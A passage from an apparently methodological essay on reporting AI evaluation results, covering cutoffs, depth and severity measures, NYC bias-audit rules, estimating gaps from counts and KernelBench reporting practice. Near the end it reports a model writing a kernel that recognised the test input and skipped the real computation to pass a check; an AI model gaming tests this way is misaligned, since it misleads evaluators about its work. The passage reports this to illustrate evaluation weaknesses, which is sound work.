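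The fourth test matters less when the consequences change at an exact value. If a filter blocks replies at 7, it doesn't matter that a cutoff of 6 would rank two models differently. But most harms grow gradually, and graders confuse neighbouring scores, so evaluators usually need to check nearby cutoffs.

The comparison of Models A and B at a cutoff of 7 fails the fourth test. The cutoff passes the third if the grader's instructions describe a real change between a 6 and a 7, such as from offering to delete a user's files to deleting them, but not if they define a 7 only as "somewhat worse than a 6".

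*KernelBench*'s speedup cutoff of 1 is a better choice, because replacing a program with a slower one is usually pointless. A developer who relies on this cutoff should still check that the result doesn't depend on kernels that are only 1% faster.

### Adding depth to a count

Economists faced a similar problem with the poverty rate, the share of people whose income is below a poverty line. This is a headcount, like GiveWell's share of families earning $20,000 or less. Sen (1976), in *Poverty: An Ordinal Approach to Measurement*, objected that a headcount doesn't measure how poor the poor are. It can fall when money moves from a very poor person to someone just below the line.

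Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, put the headcount in a family of measures that also includes depth and severity:

$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y_i < z}\left(\frac{z - y_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here N is the number of people, z is the poverty line, and the sum covers everyone whose income y is below z. With α = 0, each poor person counts as 1, so the result is the headcount. With α = 1, each counts in proportion to how far their income falls short, which gives the depth of poverty. With α = 2, the formula squares the shortfalls, so the poorest count for more and the result measures severity.

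Suppose the line is $20,000 and three of ten families fall below it, with incomes of $5,000, $12,000 and $19,000. The government then takes $1,000 from the poorest family and gives it to the one with $19,000.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount (α = 0) | 30% | 20% |
| Depth (α = 1) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Severity (α = 2) | 0.0725 | 0.08 |

Poverty measured by headcount has fallen by a third. Its depth is unchanged because it would still take the same amount of money to bring everyone up to the line, and its severity has risen because the poorest family is worse off.

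The same idea works for scores above a cutoff. For Models A and B, a conversation's excess is its score minus 6, or zero if the score is 6 or below.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 6 | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Depth (mean excess over 6) | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| Severity (mean squared excess) | 1.75 | 0.30 | 5.8 |

Model A has six severe conversations and Model B has three, and Model A's are also worse on average. Model A's six scores are a total of 13 points above 6, and Model B's three are a total of 4 points above it. Dividing each total by 20 conversations gives depths of 0.65 for Model A and 0.2 for Model B.

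Depth is also less sensitive to cases near the cutoff. If all seven of Model B's 6s became 7s, its share above 6 would jump from 15% to 50%, passing Model A's 30%. Its depth would rise only to 0.55, still below Model A's 0.65, because depth is the sum of the shares at or above 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the change affects only the first.

Which model has the greater depth still depends on the baseline. Model A also has the higher figure above 5, but Model B has the higher figure above 4 (1.45 against 1.25). Depth treats each step above the baseline as equally serious, while severity gives extreme scores more weight. This makes severity more vulnerable to grading errors, because a single 10 accounts for 16 of the 35 squared points behind Model A's figure. With only 20 conversations per model, chance could plausibly explain the difference in depth.

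### New York City's rule for hiring software

New York City's rules on hiring software use a cutoff to look for bias. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using certain automated tools to assess candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor compares the share selected from each sex and ethnic group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group above it. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get its impact ratio.

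The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a worked example of a tool that scores 168 people for "culture fit". In the example, 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. The law doesn't set an acceptable ratio, but people in the field commonly use a federal guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of bias.

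An earlier draft of the rule compared groups' average scores, which are easy to manipulate. *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits*, from Holistic AI, a company that audits such tools, points out that adding the same number to every score raises the ratio of the averages. If women average 20 and men 26, the ratio is 0.77. Adding 30 points to every score makes the averages 50 and 56 and raises the ratio to 0.89, although the order of the candidates hasn't changed. The share of each group above the median would stay the same, so the cutoff was an improvement.

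The median also passes the second test, because the city fixed the method in advance, so an employer can't search for a flattering cutoff. It does badly on the first and third, because its value depends on who applied, and the consequences change at the median only if the employer advances the top half of candidates.

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows that the result can also fail the fourth test. In one of its examples, two groups' scores both average 50 but have different spreads. If the standard deviations are 5 and 15, half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But an employer who accepts only scores above 65 would take about 16% of the group with the wider spread and 0.1% of the other.

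The researchers, from Holistic AI, then examined 77,460 real candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cutoff. The researchers checked each model for bias by sex and by ethnicity, which gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the same groups had a ratio below 0.8 whether the researchers used the median or the company's cutoff. In each of the other four, all for ethnicity, one group had a ratio below 0.8 under only one of the two.

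| Scoring model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

In three of the four cases, the city's method would have missed a ratio below 0.8 in the company's actual decisions. In the first, the two ratios are nearly equal and count as a disagreement only because they fall on opposite sides of the 0.8 cutoff. Models 3 and 5 are more convincing cases, since their ratios differ by about 0.1.

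Filippi and colleagues proposed two measures that use every cutoff, from accepting everyone to accepting nobody: the average impact ratio, and the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. The average was 0.83 for the affected group under model 3 and 0.84 under model 5, so it would have missed both of the clearer cases. Like the AUC, it has the weakness of giving weight to cutoffs that the company would never use. The second measure flagged all three missed cases, but also the Asian group under model 2, whose ratio at the real cutoff was 0.912.

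The researchers accept that auditors who know the employer's real cutoff should use it. When auditors don't know it, the researchers' measures can give more weight to the cutoffs an employer is likely to use, much as Cabitza and colleagues recommend for medicine.

Rates for small groups are imprecise whatever the cutoff. In the city's "culture fit" example, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33, the lowest in the table. The 95% Wilson interval for their 25% share runs from 9% to 53%. The rule requires employers to publish the number of candidates in each group, but not a confidence interval.

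Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had no effective system for enforcing the law, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The city had received very few complaints, and when the comptroller's staff rechecked a sample of companies the city had reviewed, they found many more possible violations.

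## What should a report contain, and what can be recovered from one that gives only counts?

A report should give the score of every test item, or at least enough of the cumulative curve for readers to try other cutoffs. Readers can work out only a wide range for the mean and the median from a single count. Counts at several cutoffs are much more useful, and readers can sometimes use them to estimate the gap between two groups almost as accurately as they could from the full scores.

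### What a single count rules out

Suppose the only result in a report is that 30% of a model's conversations scored 7 or higher on a scale from 1 to 10. The mean score is lowest if those conversations all scored 7 and the other 70% all scored 1. It is highest if they all scored 10 and the rest all scored 6.

$$\text{lowest mean} = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 7 = 2.8$$

$$\text{highest mean} = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 10 = 7.2$$

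The median must be 6 or lower, because 70% of the scores are, but it could be as low as 1.

This is Model A's count. Model B's 15% puts its mean between 1.9 and 6.6. The two ranges overlap, so a reader can't tell which model has the higher mean, and the medians could also be in either order.

A second cutoff narrows the possible medians and means. If the report adds that 30% of Model A's conversations and 90% of Model B's scored 4 or higher, Model A's median must be between 1 and 3 and Model B's between 4 and 6, so Model B's is higher. The ranges for the means shrink to 2.8–5.1 for Model A and 4.15–6.3 for Model B, which still overlap. With the shares at all nine cutoffs, a reader can calculate both means exactly.

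### Estimating a gap from one cutoff

A reader can get further by assuming that both models' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. The calculation uses the probit of a share, which is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, for example, and the probit of 2.3% is about −2. If a model's scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

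$$\text{probit(share above } c) = \frac{\mu - c}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting one model's probit from the other's removes the cutoff c and leaves the difference between their means, in standard deviations. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations raised the share by very different amounts at a central cutoff and at one in the tail, but the difference in probits is 0.2 at both.

| Shares above the cutoff | Probits | Difference |
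|---|---|---|
| 50% and 57.9% | 0 and 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2.3% and 3.6% | −2.0 and −1.8 | 0.2 |

The method can fail badly if the assumption is wrong. Here are its results for Models A and B at four cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Model A | Model B | Estimated gap (positive if B's mean is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 75% | +1.2 |
| 6 | 30% | 50% | +0.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 15% | −0.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 5% | −0.8 |

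If the assumption were right, the four estimates would differ only by chance. Chance could explain some of the differences, since each estimate has a standard error of about 0.4 to 0.6, but the main problem is that Model A's scores form two clumps rather than a bell curve. A reader who had only the counts at 7 would conclude that Model A's mean was half a standard deviation higher, and could not detect the mistake.

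### Estimating a gap from several cutoffs

Education researchers faced this problem after the No Child Left Behind Act, because many states published the share of pupils in categories such as "basic" and "proficient" but not average scores. A 2007 report found that the figures needed to calculate the gap between Black and white pupils were available for only about half the states. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, compared six ways of estimating such gaps from the categories alone.

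One of the better methods works like this:

1. For each cutoff, convert the share of each group below it to a probit.
2. Plot the lower-scoring group's probits against the higher-scoring group's, with one point per cutoff.
3. Fit a straight line with slope m and intercept b, and calculate the gap in standard deviations:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b}{\sqrt{(m^2+1)/2}}$$

The slope reflects any difference in spread between the groups, so the method doesn't require equal spreads. It assumes only that some way of stretching the scale, the same for both groups, would make both distributions normal, so they don't have to be normal on the published scale.

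Ho and Reardon tested the methods on 490 real gaps. They estimated each gap using only the shares at three cutoffs, then compared the estimate with the gap calculated from the full scores. With well-placed cutoffs, the best methods' typical error was about 0.01 standard deviations, compared with a typical gap of about 0.75. With cutoffs mostly towards the top of the scale, the typical error was still below 0.03. The methods also did well on simulated data that broke the normality assumption. But joining the points without converting them to probits underestimated large gaps by almost 10%.

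These errors don't include sampling error, because each estimate and its target came from the same pupils. With 20 conversations per model, chance would matter far more than the method. Ho and Reardon also advise caution when measuring trends, since changes from year to year are much smaller than gaps between groups. Some of the methods fail if a group has nobody in the top or bottom category, because the probit of 0% is infinite. Empty categories would be common in tests of rare, severe behaviour by AI models.

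For Models A and B, reporting several cutoffs would at least reveal the problem. As the cutoff rises from 4 to 7, Model A's share stays at 30% while Model B's falls from 90% to 15%. The four points on the plot therefore lie on a horizontal line. That line fits them perfectly, but its slope of zero would mean that Model B's scores had no spread, which can't be true because Model B's share falls. The full scores give a gap of 0.76 on Ho and Reardon's measure, meaning that a random conversation with Model B scores higher than one with Model A about 70% of the time, counting ties as half.

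### What to include

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The score of every item | Readers can calculate any other summary and compare models item by item |
| The cumulative curve | It gives the share above every cutoff and shows whether two models' curves cross |
| The median and a high percentile | Typical results and the worst results can rank models differently |
| Any cutoff used, with the reason for it | Readers can judge whether anything important changes at that value |
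| The shares at neighbouring cutoffs | A conclusion that holds at only one cutoff is fragile |
| An interval for the difference between models | Separate intervals for each model don't show whether the difference could be chance |
| The numbers of items and of runs per item | Ten runs of 30 scenarios usually provide less information than one run of 300 |

Item scores are the most important thing to report, because readers can use them to work out most of the rest. Averages can hide important failures. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that was better at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, but missed several cancers that all six had found.

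Keeping the full outputs is also worthwhile, because they can be rescored if the scoring turns out to be wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small language models on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. When the prompt asked five models to reason step by step, their measured accuracy fell by 72–88% because the scoring program looked for the answer at the start of each reply. It usually marked a reply that began with reasoning as wrong, whatever answer the model eventually gave. The researchers had saved the replies, and rescoring them recovered about 94% of the lost accuracy.

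A check of neighbouring cutoffs takes little space, as a small table in the same study shows. Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked the models how confident they were, but some replies contained no readable number, so they included a prompt's results only if at least 80% of the replies had one. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the five models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. According to the table, inclusion cutoffs of 70% and 90% would have changed these gaps by at most 2 points. This is a mild test, since each average covers no more than three prompts, but it rules out the suspicion that they picked 80% to get the result.

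### How published reports compare

Research on kernels comes closer to this standard than most AI evaluation. In its first results, from February 2025, *KernelBench* plotted the share of correct kernels above each of a range of speedups. At that time, the best models beat PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on fewer than 20% of the problems.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models under stricter rules. It turned on a faster arithmetic mode in PyTorch, which takes one line of code, and checked each kernel on hidden inputs. Each model had five attempts per problem, and only its fastest correct kernel counted. The table shows four of the models.

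| Model | Problems solved correctly | Problems where it beat PyTorch | Geometric mean speedup of correct kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 42.9% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.61 |

GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch on most problems but 12% slower on average, because the margins were larger where they were slower. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low averages to most kernels being modestly slower than PyTorch. That fits most of the seven models, but it can't be true of GPT-5.5 across all the problems, since more than half of its kernels were faster. Readers given only the average couldn't have known that.

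The last two models in the table also rank differently by count than by average. Gemini 3 Flash beat PyTorch more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but its kernels were slower on average. Neither lead is secure, because the counts differ by only about eight problems, and the average leaves out the problems each model failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed more.

The choice of baseline mattered even more than the choice of summary. Under the standard *KernelBench* rules, GPT-5.5's average speedup was 1.43 instead of 0.88, which makes the same model look much faster than PyTorch rather than somewhat slower. Poor timing can also distort every summary. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that the benchmark's creators had to resize many problems because the fixed overhead of starting a kernel could take up most of the measured time.

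Reporting two or three cutoffs instead of one makes a report more informative with little extra work. For example, *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports that on the second level of *KernelBench*, a system called QiMeng-Kernel beat the baseline on 86% of problems but more than doubled the baseline's speed on only 12%. A reader who saw only the first figure might imagine much larger gains.

In *D2K-Bench*, expert advice on how to design each kernel appears to help the model GLM-5.3 only when results are counted at the higher of two cutoffs. With the advice, the model beat the baseline's speed (a cutoff of 1) on 16 of 26 tasks, compared with 17 without it, but more than doubled the baseline's speed (a cutoff of 2) on nine tasks, compared with five.

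*CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes an AI system's results on 209 kernel problems, has the fullest short report among these papers. A chart shows one dot per problem, and the text gives a geometric mean speedup of 4.40 and a median of 3.78. The text also reports that 39 kernels were at least ten times as fast as the baseline, two were at least 100 times as fast, and two were slower. The largest speedup, 1,062, would add about 5 to an ordinary mean, but removing it would lower the geometric mean only from 4.40 to about 4.29. The researchers also disclose that they got an average of 11.2 on their own machines with a different baseline, and explain why readers should use the lower figure.

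*KernelOPT* (2026) goes further in one respect, with a table that lists speedups and reasons for failures across all 250 *KernelBench* problems. But a cutoff can remove information even from item-level data. A Stanford website has *KernelBench* results for each problem, but only as correct or incorrect, so readers can't use them to study speed.

Most of the field reports much less. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) introduced a shared format for evaluation results, with fields for standard errors, confidence intervals and item scores. They have used it to collect results for over 22,000 models. The results came in 31 different formats, and on average only 30% of the entries in a format gave the sample size behind the uncertainty estimate.

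In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 results from the same collection. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Some of this information may be in the original papers but not in the database, so the figure partly reflects how hard the information is to find.

### Rewriting a claim

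"Model A shows the behaviour twice as often as Model B" is a fair description of 30% and 15%, but it leaves out almost everything a reader needs. Even the "twice" is very uncertain, because a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.6 to 6.9. An honest version could read:

> A grader scored 20 conversations with each model on a scale from 1 to 10. Model B usually behaved worse, with a median score of 5.5 compared with 2 for Model A. But the two worst conversations were Model A's, and its 90th percentile was 8 compared with 7 for Model B. Six of Model A's conversations and three of Model B's scored 7 or higher. Chance could easily explain this difference of 15 percentage points (95% interval: −11 to +39). We had no particular reason to choose 7, and at a cutoff of 6 the counts are six for Model A and ten for Model B. We ran each conversation once. The appendix contains all 40 scores and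 the cumulative curves.

If there is room for only one sentence, it could be "In a small test, Model B usually behaved worse, but Model A had the two worst conversations." This is barely longer than the original claim and much harder to misread.

### What fuller reporting costs

Space is the least serious obstacle to reporting every score. The scores of Models A and B fit in a ten-row table, and a longer list can go in an appendix or a data file. Preparing the data is harder. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that labelling each item's features is laborious, and that researchers may fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish first. But Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so withholding results can be expensive for others.

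Seven numbers in a headline would be worse than one, because readers have limited attention and most would skip them. The short paragraph above can go in the main text, with the curve beside it and the item scores elsewhere. Long checklists also put off the people who have to complete them. Researchers have seldom adopted this kind of documentation, according to Reuel and colleagues, whose own system fills in what it can automatically and accepts incomplete records.

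Leakage is the strongest reason to withhold details from a report. If evaluators publish their test items, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will mean less. Models can also exploit details of a test shown in the prompt. One *KernelBench* problem required replacing negative numbers with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. All the test inputs were positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the size of the test input and returned it unchanged. The kernel passed the standard check with a speedup of 374. Zhang and colleagues caught such tricks by running kernels on altered inputs, including negative ones, but they warn that developers could eventually anticipate a fixed set of hidden tests.

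Evaluators can usually publish the scores without publishing the items. A file with an anonymous code for each item and every model's score on it lets readers draw the curves, try other cutoffs and make paired comparisons. If the file also shows which items share a scenario, readers can account for that in the confidence intervals. They would still need the conversations themselves to check whether the grader was right. The evaluator could show those to a few outside reviewers, or publish a sample and stop using the published items in future tests.
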